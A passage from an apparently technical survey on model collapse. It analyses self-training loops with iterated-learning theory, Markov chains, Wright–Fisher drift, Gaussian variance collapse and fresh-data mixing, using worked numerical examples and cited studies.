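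Human experiments show the same kind of forgetting. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (Chazelle and Wang, 2016) describes one in which the first participant saw 20 noisy points along a falling line and redrew them from memory for the next participant. After nine such passes, the points followed a rising line. The participants presumably had a prior that favoured rising lines, though nobody had told them to expect one.

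### A two-hypothesis example

Let the prior be (0.8, 0.2), and let each learner see one observation that points to the teacher's hypothesis with probability 0.9 and to the other one with probability 0.1. An observation that points to the first hypothesis raises its probability from 0.8 to 0.72/0.74, or 0.973. An observation that points to the second lowers it to 0.08/0.26, or 0.308. A teacher with the first hypothesis therefore passes it on with probability 0.9 × 0.973 + 0.1 × 0.308 = 0.906. The other entries follow in the same way:

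| | to first | to second |
|---|---|---|
| from first | 0.906 | 0.094 |
| from second | 0.374 | 0.626 |

The probabilities of the two hypotheses converge to (0.8, 0.2), because there the flow from first to second, 0.8 × 0.094, equals the flow back, 0.2 × 0.374. The second eigenvalue is 0.906 − 0.374 = 0.53, so the influence of the starting hypothesis halves about every 1.1 rounds. If the initial teacher has the second hypothesis, the first has probability 0.37 after one round, 0.57 after two and 0.77 after five.

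Chains of this type are always reversible, since P(i)K(i, j) = P(j)K(j, i). Their eigenvalues are never negative, so the error doesn't change sign from round to round as it did in the cycles of the previous section. With two hypotheses, the second eigenvalue is 1 minus the sum of P(d|1)P(d|2)/P(d) over all datasets d. If the two hypotheses often produce the same data, this sum is large and the influence of the starting hypothesis fades quickly.

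### Learners that pick the most probable hypothesis

A learner could instead always choose the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability (maximum a posteriori estimation). This gives the learner the best chance of picking the teacher's hypothesis, but it changes the limit.

In the example, an observation that points to the second hypothesis raises its posterior probability to 0.692, so a maximising learner always adopts the hypothesis the observation points to. Each hypothesis then passes to the next learner with probability 0.9, so the matrix is symmetric and the limit is (0.5, 0.5), unaffected by the prior. If the observation is only 75% accurate, the first hypothesis has a posterior probability of 0.57 even when the observation points to the second. The learner therefore always picks the first hypothesis, and the limit is (1, 0). The switch happens where the accuracy of the observation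 equals the larger prior probability, here 80%.

More data can move the limit in either direction. With two observations per round, the learner sometimes sees one of each kind, and the prior breaks the tie in favour of the first hypothesis. The second hypothesis loses 19% of its probability each round and the first loses only 1%, so the limit is (0.95, 0.05).

| Observations per round | Sampling: limit for first hypothesis | Sampling: half-life in rounds | Maximising: limit for first hypothesis | Maximising: half-life in rounds |
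|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 75% accurate | 0.80 | 0.4 | 1.00 | immediate |
| 1, 90% accurate | 0.80 | 1.1 | 0.50 | 3.1 |
| 2, 90% accurate | 0.80 | 2.5 | 0.95 | 3.1 |
| 5, 90% accurate | 0.80 | 17 | 0.50 | 40 |
| 10, 90% accurate | 0.80 | 292 | 0.92 | 389 |

Griffiths and Kalish show that maximising learners carry out stochastic expectation-maximisation, a statistical algorithm, without any fixed observations. From results on that algorithm, they conclude that the limit should be centred roughly on the hypothesis with the highest prior probability. This approximation can be poor, as the rows with a limit of 0.50 show. In their two-language example, the first language is more probable in the limit as long as the two languages sometimes agree, because the learner then chooses the first language whenever an observation is uninformative.

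Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths, in *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, use the same effect to explain how a weak bias can produce a strong regularity. Their toy languages assign each of four meanings to one of four classes, which gives 256 languages. The prior slightly favours regular languages: a language with all meanings in one class has prior probability 0.0058, and one with four different classes has 0.0034. Each learner sees m examples, with 5% noise, and picks the most probable language. The four completely regular languages together have 2.3% of the prior probability, but in the limit they have 58% if m is 10, 70% if m is 6 and 84% if m is 3.

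The amplification comes from gaps in the data. Suppose, ignoring noise, a learner has seen three of the four meanings, all in the same class. A sampling learner puts the missing meaning in that class with probability 13/43, or about 30%. A maximising learner always does, because that class is slightly more probable than any other single class. Dowman and colleagues find that the strength of the bias often has no effect on the limit, and that the order in which the prior ranks the languages matters most.

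Whether learners sample or maximise determines how much linguists can infer about them from the languages they end up with. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* discusses the sceptical view that transmission only turns learners' built-in biases into properties of languages. That view holds exactly if learners sample, but it fails if they maximise, because the same prior then leads to different languages depending on how many examples each generation passes to the next.

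### How long the original data matter

With sampling learners, the amount of data does not change the limit, but more data slows convergence. The half-lives in the table rise from one round to almost 300 as the number of observations goes from one to ten. A loop with plenty of data can converge too slowly for the limit to matter.

The number of hypotheses has a much weaker effect. Rafferty, Griffiths and Klein (2014), in *Analyzing the rate at which languages lose the influence of a common ancestor*, model a language as n binary parameters or as an ordering of n constraints. They find that the loop loses the influence of the first language after on the order of n log n generations. Thirty binary parameters define more than a billion languages, yet 30 × ln 30 is only about 100. The chain that replaces one of n bits with a coin flip in each round has a similar formula, and for a similar reason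 if we suppose that each learner lacks evidence on about one parameter and fills it in from the prior. The first language has lost its influence once every parameter has been filled in this way, and the last few parameters take longest to be reached.

These researchers wanted to know whether languages resemble each other because people find the same things easy to learn or because the languages share an ancestor. In a self-training loop, the corresponding question is whether the current model still reflects the real data, which it does if the loop has run for much less than its mixing time.

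### Longer training sessions

Chazelle and Wang show that the loop can keep its original hypothesis forever if each learner sees slightly more data than the one before. No new real data enter the loop after the first round. They measure how different two hypotheses are by d² = 1 − (Σ √(ab))², where a and b are the probabilities that the two hypotheses give to the same observation, and the sum runs over all observations. Let d be the smallest distance from the original hypothesis to any other, p the prior probability of the original hypothesis and n the number of hypotheses. If learner t sees

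m(t) = (4/d²) × ln(nt/(εp))

observations, then every learner in the infinite series has the original hypothesis with probability at least 1 − ε.

The proof shows that the probability of the loop leaving the original hypothesis in round t is at most a constant times exp(−d²m(t)/2). With this choice of m(t), the bound shrinks like 1/t², and its sum over all rounds is less than ε. The influence of the start therefore never disappears, as in the previous section's loop whose steps shrank like 0.1/t².

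For the two hypotheses above, d² is 0.64. To keep the less probable hypothesis with probability 95%, the formula requires 34 observations in the first round, 77 in round 1,000 and 120 in round one million. The growth hardly matters here, because a loop that stays at 34 observations forever has a half-life of about 100 million rounds. Hypotheses that are hard to tell apart require many more observations. If each observation is only 51% accurate, d² falls to 0.0004 and the first round requires about 53,000.

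Chazelle and Wang also study continuous hypotheses, where wrong hypotheses can be arbitrarily close to the right one. In their Gaussian version, the amount of data that suffices grows roughly in proportion to t, but it falls back to roughly log t if learners choose their teachers at random.

### Using the loop to measure a model's prior

A frozen language model can serve as the learner. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, ran such loops with GPT-4. In one task, they gave the model a man's current age and asked it to predict how long he would live. A program then drew a new age uniformly between 1 and the predicted lifespan, and GPT-4 received this age as the next question, with no memory of the previous one. The program supplies the likelihood and GPT-4 supplies the posterior. If GPT-4 samples from a Bayesian posterior,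 the predictions converge to its prior for lifespans. The procedure is meant to lose the starting value, a loss that harms a replacement loop.

They ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each task, at temperature 1 to imitate sampling from the posterior. By their statistical test, the chains converged after 2 rounds for lifespans, 5 for film running times, 8 for the reigns of pharaohs and 11 for box-office takings. The box-office estimate leaves only one round to check that the distribution stays the same.

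For coin flips, the table shows convergence after one round, but the paper also describes the distribution of estimates drifting gradually towards a U shape, with most estimates near 0 or 1. The Mann–Whitney test probably caused this discrepancy, because it detects whether one set of numbers tends to be higher than another. The chains started symmetrically, from 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, so their estimates could spread equally in both directions and pass the test while the distribution was still changing.

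To check that the recovered distributions act as priors, Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4 for separate judgments about how strongly a protein causes or prevents the expression of a gene. They predicted these judgments with three Bayesian models that differed only in the prior. For proteins that cause expression, the correlation with GPT-4's judgments was 0.86 with the recovered prior, 0.85 with a uniform prior and 0.79 with a prior from earlier work on human reasoning. For proteins that prevent it, the correlations were 0.79, 0.72 and 0.68, although the uniform prior had a slightly smaller average error there. The recovered prior is useful, but the uniform prior does nearly as well, so the test provides little evidence about whether GPT-4 updates by Bayes' rule. Zhu and Griffiths assume that it does and cite other work in support.

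### Rephrasing without a likelihood

When a model rephrases its own output, the loop is described by a single matrix over sentences, with no separate likelihood or prior. Geng and colleagues found that with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next word, most chains soon repeated one sentence or alternated between a few. With sampling, chains kept producing new sentences for much longer.

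The convergence theorem applies to the sampled loop if the program samples from the model's full probabilities and caps the length. Any sentence can then follow any other with some tiny probability, so there is exactly one limit. Geng and colleagues instead used top-p sampling, a common shortcut that keeps only the most likely words that together make up 90% of the probability. Many transitions then have probability zero, and the chain may have several closed classes.

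One test of whether the loop settles ran GPT-4o-mini for 500 rounds from each of 450 starting sentences, 150 each from books, film scripts and news stories. On average, a chain produced between 104 and 163 different sentences, depending on the source. In the last 50 rounds, 66% to 76% of the chains still produced at least one sentence that had not appeared before, while 5% to 11% had narrowed to three sentences or fewer. Exact repetition is a strict criterion, because even a changed comma counts as a new sentence.

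They also estimated a small transition matrix for each chain. Each sentence that the chain visited at least five times had its own state (there were usually about ten), and all other sentences shared one more. They fitted the matrix on the first half of the run and tested it on the second. Its stationary distribution was at a total variation distance of 0.31 to 0.41 from the frequencies in the second half, whereas the first-half frequencies were closer, at 0.25 to 0.33.

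Geng and colleagues describe the gap between 1 and the second eigenvalue as narrow and conclude that the chains have not settled. The conclusion seems right, but the estimated gap does not support it. A gap of 0.30 to 0.41 corresponds to a half-life of less than two rounds, so if the small matrix were accurate, the chains would have settled within a few dozen rounds. The matrix probably leaves out the slow part of the process. It merges hundreds of rare sentences into one state, which hides any drift among them, and where the chain goes next depends on which of them it is in. The fitting procedure also adds half a count to every possible transition, which makes the estimated loop mix faster than the real one.

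This loop doesn't necessarily reduce diversity. If the columns of a matrix also sum to one, a round can never lower the entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. Rephrasing matrices lack this property, so a round can raise or lower the entropy. A loop that begins with a single sentence starts at zero entropy, which can only rise at first.

### A loop that retrains from the same base

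Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, apply the theory of iterated learning to retraining. They used two open seven-billion-parameter language models, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, and ran each condition with five random seeds. In each of ten rounds, the latest model generated 50,000 continuations of short prompts, at temperature 0.8 and top-p 0.95. They then fine-tuned the original base model on this text, so every round started from the same model, just as every learner in the theory starts from the same prior. The rule for getting from one model to the next therefore stays the same, and the whole loop is a model chain with a fixed matrix.

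Rare features of the language disappeared first. After ten rounds with LLaMA-2, the rarest quarter of 50 types of grammatical construction had kept 32% of its original diversity, measured by entropy, and the most frequent quarter 88%. On a test set of English verbs, the share of regular forms rose from 0.62 to 0.87. It also rose in German, from 0.48 to 0.70, and in Turkish, from 0.71 to 0.91. In English, rare irregular forms such as "wrung" were replaced by the third round, while "went" lasted until the tenth. Dowman and colleagues had found a similar pattern in simulations, where only frequent meanings could stay irregular because learners saw enough examples of them.

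Guo and colleagues consider their measure of compositionality the most important test. It is the correlation between how much two sentences differ in meaning and how much they differ in grammatical form. It rose from 0.41 to 0.47 in the first three rounds, then fell to 0.31. To check that the early rise did not come from cleaning up messy text, they repeated the loop from artificial text with perfectly regular grammar. The measure then started at 0.52, reached 0.54 in the third round and ended at 0.33.

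They argue that generic accounts of model collapse predict only a steady decline, so a rise followed by a fall supports their theory that a pressure towards simple languages first creates structure and then destroys it. This evidence is weaker than they suggest, because any particular feature of the distribution can rise and then fall under a fixed matrix, even though the distance to the limit never increases. The share of plain stories in the previous section did so without any competing pressures. The rise in the control with regular text was also only 0.02.

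The comparison of the two starts is better evidence that the loop forgets its original data, because the difference in compositionality shrank from 0.11 to 0.02 over ten rounds. The comparison does not show that the loop had reached a limit, since compositionality was still falling in the loop that started from natural text, from 0.38 to 0.31 over the last three rounds.

In two further conditions, the next model trained on only 70% of the passages. Choosing them at random made no detectable difference, and the compositionality measure ended at 0.33. A random cut doesn't change the distribution of the text and only makes the sample smaller. Keeping the passages that a larger model scored best on question answering, consistency and summarisation held the measure at 0.48. The scoring changes the matrix, so there is no reason to expect the same limit. A much larger cut, to 5,000 passages per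 round, moved the peak in compositionality from the third round to the first or second, as one would expect if less data means faster forgetting.

### What "the prior" means for a trained network

Griffiths and Kalish define a learner's prior as everything that affects how easily it adopts a hypothesis, so a neural network has a prior even though nobody writes it down. That prior includes the architecture, the starting parameters, the training algorithm and the number of training steps. In the experiment of Guo and colleagues, most of the prior is in the base model.

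This definition can make the theorem trivial, because any irreducible loop has one stationary distribution, and we could call that distribution the learner's prior. The theorem is informative only if we can find the prior independently of the loop and the learner treats the data as Bayes' rule requires. Retraining probably breaks the second condition in two ways.

Training searches for parameters that fit the data well and does not draw from a posterior. Griffiths and Kalish note that one can interpret gradient descent, the usual training method for neural networks, as picking the most probable hypothesis. If so, the loop should behave more like one with maximising learners, exaggerating small preferences and reaching a limit that depends on how much text passes between rounds. The rise in regular verb forms fits this. A base model trained on human text should have learned something close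 to the 0.61 that human corpora score, yet the loop went to 0.87. Guo and colleagues say that the conditions under which fine-tuning approximates sampling from a posterior are an open problem.

Second, the theorem requires learners to know how their teachers produce data. Suppose that the learners in the two-hypothesis example sample from the posterior and still assume 90% accuracy, but the observations are 99% accurate. A teacher with the first hypothesis then almost never produces evidence against it. A learner whose teacher has the second hypothesis still adopts the first 31% of the time, because the learner gives the evidence no more weight than before. The limit moves from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.90, 0.10). Generating text at temperature 0.8 and then training on it as if it were ordinary text creates the same kind of mismatch, so the verb result cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

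The theory's account of the speed of forgetting is easier to apply to language models. In the theory, a distinction lasts if each round's data contain a lot of evidence about it. A collection of 50,000 passages has abundant evidence about word order and very little about unusual constructions, so a retraining loop may preserve word order for far more rounds than anyone will run and lose the unusual constructions in a few. It is harder to test whether the base model's prior also determines what replaces the lost constructions, because that requires knowing the prior.

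The limit of a loop depends on every row of its matrix, including rows for inputs that a single-round experiment rarely or never used, so preferences measured in one round may not be enough to predict it. In *The cognitive roots of regularization in language* (Ferdinand, Kirby and Smith, 2017), 512 participants learned either which words went with an object or which colours of marble came out of a container, with one or six items at a time. Learning words and learning six items at a time each made people's output more regular than what they had seen. When the researchers projected these biases over many generations, the effects became more complicated, and the size of the bias in one generation did not translate directly into the regularity of the final language. For a network, a developer can choose the inputs, train for one round from many starting mixtures and compute the limit of the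 resulting table. That calculation is reliable only if the table's categories leave out nothing that affects the next round, which is probably why the small matrices fitted to the rephrasing chains failed.

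## Finite samples: why an unbiased loop still loses outputs

If a replacement loop copies its training data without bias, the matrix of its output chain is the identity, and so are all its powers. The output distribution averaged over many runs therefore never changes. But if every round's dataset has the same finite size, each run eventually produces only one output. The example with the datasets AA, AB and BB showed both results.

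In any one run, an output's share of a finite dataset differs a little from its share in the model that generated the dataset. The next model learns the new share, and nothing in the loop restores the old one. The errors accumulate, and an output whose share reaches zero cannot come back.

### The chain of counts

Let every dataset contain n outputs, of which i are of type A. The fitted model gives A the share i/n, so each output in the next dataset is of type A with probability i/n. The next count therefore has a binomial distribution, and the entries of the model chain's matrix are

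K(i, j) = (n choose j) × (i/n)ʲ × (1 − i/n)ⁿ⁻ʲ.

With n = 100 and i = 10, the next count averages 10, with a standard deviation of 3. If it is 7, the count after that averages 7. The states 0 and n are absorbing, and the chain can jump to either from any other state in a single round. The probability of such a jump may be tiny, but it never falls below some fixed positive number, so the chain eventually reaches 0 or n with probability 1.

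Geneticists call this chain the Wright–Fisher model and use it to describe genetic drift, the change in gene frequencies that chance alone produces in a finite population. If each individual carries two copies of each gene, n is twice the number of individuals (*An introduction to the mathematical structure of the Wright–Fisher model*). Ronald Fisher used the model in 1922 to study how population size affects genetic variation (*Fisher’s historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio*).

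The outcome does not depend much on the details of the copying. Blythe describes a version in which a speaker remembers a fixed number of utterances, copies one at random and overwrites another, and a version in which many speakers copy from each other. For large memories, both lead to the same equation as the Wright–Fisher model, with a different unit of time, and every linguistic variant except one dies out.

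### Which output survives

The share of A is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value, because a binomial count of n draws with probability i/n averages i. The expected share therefore equals the starting share in every later round. Once the loop has settled, the share is either 0 or 1, so its expected value is the probability of ending at 1, and that probability must equal the starting share. *Understanding evolutionary and ecological dynamics using a continuum limit* derives survival probabilities with this argument.

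Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, get the same answer from the matrix. Let a(i) be the probability that A eventually disappears if its count is now i. After one more round the count is j with probability K(i, j), so a(i) must equal the average of a(j) weighted by row i of K. The formula a(i) = (n − i)/n satisfies this condition because the expected next count is i. It also gives the required values of 1 at i = 0 and 0 at i = n.

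With more than two outputs, we can follow one and treat all the others as a single type. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies this to a simple language model that estimates each next token's probability from counts. In a replacement loop, the model ends up always producing the same token in a given context, and the chance that it is a particular token equals that token's original probability. If stories start out as 60% plain, 30% mixed and 10% fanciful, then 60% of runs end with only plain stories, 30% with only mixed ones and 10% with only fanciful ones. The average over runs is still (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), as the identity matrix predicts, although no single run ends with that mix.

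### How fast diversity shrinks

We can measure diversity by H, the probability that two independent outputs from the model differ, which equals 1 minus the sum of the squared shares. If we pick two outputs at random from the next dataset, with replacement, we pick the same one twice with probability 1/n. Otherwise they are independent draws from the old model and differ with probability H. The expected diversity of the next model is therefore (1 − 1/n)H, and after m rounds it is (1 − 1/n)ᵐ times the original. The factor 1 − 1/n is also the largest eigenvalue of K below 1.

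With n outputs per round, diversity halves about every 0.69n rounds, which is 69 rounds for n = 100 and 693,000 for n = 1 million. Seddik and colleagues also bound the expected number of rounds until only one output is left. For two equally common outputs and n = 100, their bounds are 100 and 4,951 rounds. Based on simulations, they suspect that the true time grows in proportion to n, while their upper bound grows in proportion to n². An approximation from population genetics also grows in proportion to n, and it gives about 139 rounds for this example.

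### How long a rare output lasts

H depends mostly on the common outputs, and rare ones can vanish long before it changes noticeably. Suresh and colleagues therefore calculate how long a single output survives. If its count is i, the next dataset misses it with probability (1 − i/n)ⁿ, which is at most e⁻ⁱ. Applying this inequality repeatedly, from the last round back to the first, gives a lower bound. An output that occurs c times in the original data is still present after k rounds with probability at least

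1 − exp(−c × g(k)), where g(1) = 1 and g(k+1) = 1 − exp(−g(k)).

The values of g fall slowly, from 1 to 0.632 to 0.469, and reach 0.172 in round 10. An output that occurs five times therefore survives ten rounds with probability at least 1 − exp(−0.86), or about 0.58.

| Occurrences in the original data | Survives 10 rounds | Survives 100 rounds | Survives 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
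| 5 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 50 | above 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.09 |
| 500 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | 0.63 |

For large k, g(k) is close to 2/k, so an output has an even chance of lasting a little under 3c rounds. The size of the dataset enters the formula only through c. The bound is nearly exact for rare outputs, since Suresh and colleagues prove an upper bound close to it, and it matched their simulations.

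The formula was tested on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, by fitting n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it, and generating a million tokens per round. The theory strictly covers only single-word frequencies, but it also gave good predictions of how many distinct word sequences survived in the models with longer contexts.

### Learners that never rule anything out

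In population genetics, mutation prevents the loss of variety, because a type that has died out can reappear. *Words as alleles* (Reali and Griffiths, 2010) shows that a learner's prior can have the same effect. The prior is the source of the constant mutation rate that Blythe describes for chains of learners who estimate word frequencies. With a symmetric prior, a learner who adopts the average of its posterior in effect adds the same small number γ to every count. If there are two outputs and A appears i times in n samples, the new share of A is (i + γ)/(n + 2γ), which is above zero even if i is zero.

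The average output chain is then no longer the identity. With n = 100 and γ = 1, about 1% of each output's probability moves to the other in every round. The average share approaches one half from any start, with a half-life of 35 rounds. No state of the model chain is absorbing.

A single run still wanders, and γ determines how far. For large n, the long-run probability of a share x is proportional to [x(1 − x)]^(2γ−1). If γ = 1, shares near one half are most common. If γ = 0.05, one of the two outputs has more than 99% of the probability in about 64% of rounds, so the run looks collapsed most of the time and occasionally switches from one output to the other. *Words as alleles* uses this kind of model to account for the S-shaped curve of language change and the link between a word's frequency and its risk of extinction, without assuming that speakers prefer any word.

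The final layer of a neural language model gives every token a probability above zero, which rules out strict absorption if the program samples from the full distribution. This protects a rare word only if the network still gives it a reasonable probability after it disappears from the training data, and top-p sampling removes even that protection.

### Gaussian models: a steady average and a vanishing variance

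The average over runs also behaves differently from a single run when the outputs are numbers and the model is a Gaussian. One of the loops that Suresh and colleagues analyse fits a mean and a variance to n numbers in each round, then generates n new ones. The new variance is the old one multiplied by a random factor that averages exactly 1, if the estimator divides by n − 1 as usual. The variance is therefore a martingale, so its expected value never changes, but in almost every run the variance itself goes to zero.

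The variance shrinks in a typical run because each round multiplies it by a random factor. A rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves 99% of the original value, so equal percentage rises and falls cause a net loss. The logarithm of the variance falls by about 1/n per round on average, so after k rounds a typical run has about e^(−k/n) of its original variance. A few runs with very large variances keep the average across runs constant.

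Suresh and colleagues prove that after k rounds the standard deviation still exceeds ε with probability at most (σ/ε) × exp(−k/(4n − 1)), where σ is its original value. For n = 100, a run therefore has at least a 95% chance of having lost nine tenths of its standard deviation after about 2,100 rounds. Treating the logarithm of the variance as a random walk gives an estimate of about 1,300 rounds, so the bound is loose. Suresh and colleagues also prove nearly the same bound for an equal mixture of two Gaussians, using an approximate estimator.

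*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* simulates 10,000 loops with n = 100, a known mean and an initial variance of 1. The variance was below 0.05 in about 10% of runs after 100 rounds and in more than 70% after 500. By then, the largest variance in any run exceeded 10,000, and the average squared error exceeded 12,000. The average error alone would suggest that the outputs were spreading out, even though most loops were producing nearly identical numbers.

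The mean of the fitted Gaussian also moves at random in each round, by an amount proportional to the current standard deviation. As the standard deviation goes to zero, the steps shrink and the mean settles on a random value. *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* (ICML 2026) finds that drift in the mean and contraction of the variance contribute equally to the loss of information. Estimating the variance therefore doubles the rate of loss compared with a loop where the variance is known.

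We can check the equality for a single round with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. For large n, the errors in the mean and the variance each add about 1/(2n) to the divergence on average. In well-behaved models fitted by maximum likelihood, each further parameter adds about the same amount, so a model with many parameters loses information faster from the same amount of data.

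The paper also proves that no estimator can fundamentally improve on this rate. Multiplying each estimated variance by e^(1/n) removes the downward trend in the logarithm of the variance, but the logarithm still takes a random step every round because the correction cannot recover the information lost in sampling. After 500 rounds with n = 100, a typical run's variance would be too large or too small by a factor of about 20.

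### Random walks and growing datasets

If the variance σ² is known and each round re-estimates only the mean from n samples, the mean follows a random walk. Each round adds an independent error with variance σ²/n, so after T rounds the total error has variance Tσ²/n. With n = 100 and T = 500, the standard deviation of the error is about 2.2σ. The outputs become less accurate as the mean drifts, but they stay as diverse as the original data because the model's variance is fixed.

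A random step can also move a model closer to the truth. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* examines how often a model trained on synthetic data ends up closer than the model trained on real data. For a Gaussian mean with equal dataset sizes, the probability is about 35% after one synthetic round, 18% after ten and 6% after 100. Identifying the runs that improved would require more real data.

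Larger datasets make the steps smaller. If the dataset in round t has n(t) outputs, the total variance of the error is the sum of 1/n(t) over all rounds, including the original one. This sum stays finite if the datasets grow fast enough. For example, if each dataset is twice as large as the one before, the total variance never exceeds twice that of the first estimate. Growth proportional to t is just too slow, but growth proportional to t raised to any power above 1 is enough.

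The same condition applies to the chain of counts, where round t multiplies diversity by 1 − 1/n(t). The product of these factors stays above zero exactly when the sum of 1/n(t) is finite. Some runs then keep several outputs forever, whereas if the sum is infinite, every run tends towards a single output.

| Outputs in round t | Average diversity left after 100 rounds | After 1,000 rounds | In the limit |
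|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 0.004% | 0 |
| 100 × t | 95% | 93% | 0 |
| 100 × t² | 98% | 98% | 98% |

The difference between the last two rows matters much more in theory than in practice. With linear growth, diversity tends to zero, but it takes about 10³⁰ rounds to halve. Over the first 1,000 rounds, the linear schedule generates about 50 million outputs and the quadratic one about 33 billion.

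If the estimator is biased, the datasets must grow faster. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* considers an estimator that overshoots the mean by 1/√n in every round, about as much as the random error. Random errors partly cancel, but these biases all have the same sign and add up, so the loop stays near the truth only if the sum of 1/√n(t) is finite. This requires datasets that grow faster than t². The learners that Chazelle and Wang studied needed only logarithmic growth because they chose among separate hypotheses, so a small error in the data usually did not change the choice.

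Ott's master's thesis, *Context Collapse* (2025), proves that these outcomes hold in almost every run, not only on average. Loops that fit Gaussians or linear regressions collapse unless the data grow fast enough or the developer keeps the old data.

In *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, Han, Liang and colleagues (2025) propose to avoid this growth by training a small network to select generated outputs so that each new estimate moves back towards a reference value. This adds a pull towards the truth to the random walk, much as mutation does in the chain of counts. They say that the error vanishes even with datasets of constant size, but their theorem assumes that the random error per round goes to zero, which requires the datasets to grow, however slowly. With constant datasets, the pull would keep the error bounded without eliminating it. If the filter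 removed 10% of the error in each round and n were 100, the variance of the error would level off at about 0.05. The filter also needs examples labelled as good or bad, so it brings outside information into the loop.

### Borkar's theorem for a loop that feeds only on itself

Borkar proves that collapse onto one output also occurs for more general outputs, such as whole curves over time, and not only for single numbers or a short list of types. Without outside data, the fitted distributions converge with probability one to a distribution concentrated on a single point, and chance determines which point.

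His proof extends the martingale argument. For any bounded continuous function of the outputs, such as a story's length capped at some maximum, the expected average under the next distribution equals the average under the present one. This average is therefore a bounded martingale, so it converges. A countable list of such functions is enough to identify a distribution, so the distributions themselves converge. Because the loop is memoryless and its rule doesn't change, the limit must be an absorbing state. Only distributions with a single output are absorbing, since finite sampling can change any other. If the fitted distribution is the frequencies in the sample, the loop reaches an absorbing state after finitely many rounds.

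The theorem assumes an exact fit, meaning that the model reproduces the frequencies in its training sample. A Gaussian with a known variance cannot match a finite sample exactly, and its loop wanders forever without collapsing to a single point. The set of distributions that a model can represent therefore affects how the loop ends. Any constant share of fresh data, however small, also prevents collapse to a single point. Borkar expects fitting errors to change both the limit and the path towards it, and leaves the speed of convergence to later work.

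### Slow rates and real corpora

Suresh and colleagues conclude that forgetting takes a long time when the datasets are large and the estimators are close to optimal. This is right for common features. A word that occurs a thousand times in the original data has a 50% chance of surviving almost 2,900 rounds. With a million outputs per round, the diversity measure H falls by only 0.001% in ten rounds.

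Rare features disappear much sooner, and a larger corpus always contains more of them. In natural text, roughly half of the distinct words in a corpus occur once, a sixth twice, a twelfth three times and so on. With exactly these proportions, the survival formula implies that 79% of the distinct words are left after one round, 35% after ten and 8% after 100. These percentages do not depend on the size of the corpus. In a corpus ten times as large, each word has ten times as many occurrences and lasts about ten times as long, but the corpus also contains many new words that occur only once.

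The relevant n also depends on what the model is learning. Seddik and colleagues point out that when there are many contexts, each has few training examples, so predictions for a single context should collapse quickly. If a context occurs 20 times per round and has two equally common continuations, one of them is lost after about 28 rounds on average, even if the whole corpus has billions of tokens. For whole documents, most of which occur once, a loop that only copied its training data would keep about 16% of them after ten rounds. These calculations treat each context or document separately. A neural network applies what it learns from one context to similar ones, so it may have more evidence about each context than the examples counted here.

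Sampling noise alone can explain why the retraining loop of Guo and colleagues lost rare grammatical constructions first. It cannot explain why regular verb forms became more common, because unbiased copying keeps their average share the same. The loop must therefore have been biased towards regular forms.

At large n, even a small bias outweighs the sampling noise. Suppose each round raises the odds of output A by 1% relative to output B, and both start at one half. The formula for survival under selection in *Understanding evolutionary and ecological dynamics using a continuum limit* gives A a 73% chance of replacing B entirely if n is 100, and a chance above 99.99% if n is 1,000. Larger datasets make the loop more likely to lose B, because they reduce the random fluctuations that could have offset the bias.

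## Real data in every round: adding fresh data or keeping old data

The loops so far used real data only at the start. A developer can also use real data in every round, either by mixing newly collected data into each round's synthetic data or by keeping all the old data, as an accumulation loop does.

### Fresh data give the loop a single limit

Let α be the fresh-data share, the fraction of each round's training data that the developer draws anew from the real distribution p_data. The rest comes from the current model. If generating and training together act on every distribution as the matrix P, one round is

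p(t+1) = (α p_data + (1 − α) p(t))P.

If two loops start from different models but receive the same fresh data, the fresh data cancel when we subtract one loop's distribution from the other's. Each round therefore multiplies the difference by P and by 1 − α. Multiplying by a stochastic matrix never increases the total variation distance, so each round multiplies the distance by at most 1 − α, whatever P is. The loop therefore has exactly one fixed point and approaches it from every start, even if P has several closed classes or cycles. With α = 0.1, the distance to the fixed point halves at least once every 6.6 rounds.

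Substituting the formula into itself repeatedly gives the fixed point as a series:

p* = α p_data (P + (1 − α)P² + (1 − α)²P³ + …).

Each term stands for real data of a different age. A share α of the model's output derives from real data that went through one round, a share α(1 − α) from data that went through two, and so on. The average number of rounds is 1/α. With α = 0.1, the average is ten, and 35% of the output derives from data that went through more than ten rounds.

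For example, without fresh data, the cyclic matrix F from the section on matrix powers makes a loop that starts with only mixed stories alternate forever. If fresh real stories are added, all of them mixed, with α = 0.1, the loop settles at about (0.26, 0.47, 0.26).

The argument holds only if P stays the same in every round, so it does not cover loops that sharpen or select their outputs, or neural networks whose errors depend on the mix of training data.

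### How far the limit lies from the data

Let ε be the one-round error, meaning the total variation distance between p_data and p_dataP. It measures how wrong a model is after training on real data alone. The fixed point's error satisfies

p* − p_data = (p_dataP − p_data) + (1 − α)(p* − p_data)P.

If D is the distance from p* to p_data, then D is at most ε + (1 − α)D, so D is at most ε/α. With α = 0.1, D is at most ten times ε, the error of a single round.

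In the three-state example with an absorbing plain state, the rows of P are (1, 0, 0), (0.05, 0.9, 0.05) and (0, 0.1, 0.9). If the real data are split (0.25, 0.5, 0.25), one round changes the split to (0.275, 0.475, 0.25), so ε is 0.025.

| Fresh-data share α | Limit (plain, mixed, fanciful) | Distance from the data | Bound ε/α | Half-life of the slowest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.30, 0.45, 0.25) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.0 rounds |
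| 0.1 | (0.43, 0.35, 0.21) | 0.18 | 0.25 | 5.1 rounds |
| 0.01 | (0.82, 0.11, 0.07) | 0.57 | above 1 | 17 rounds |
| 0 | (1, 0, 0) | 0.75 | none | 23 rounds |

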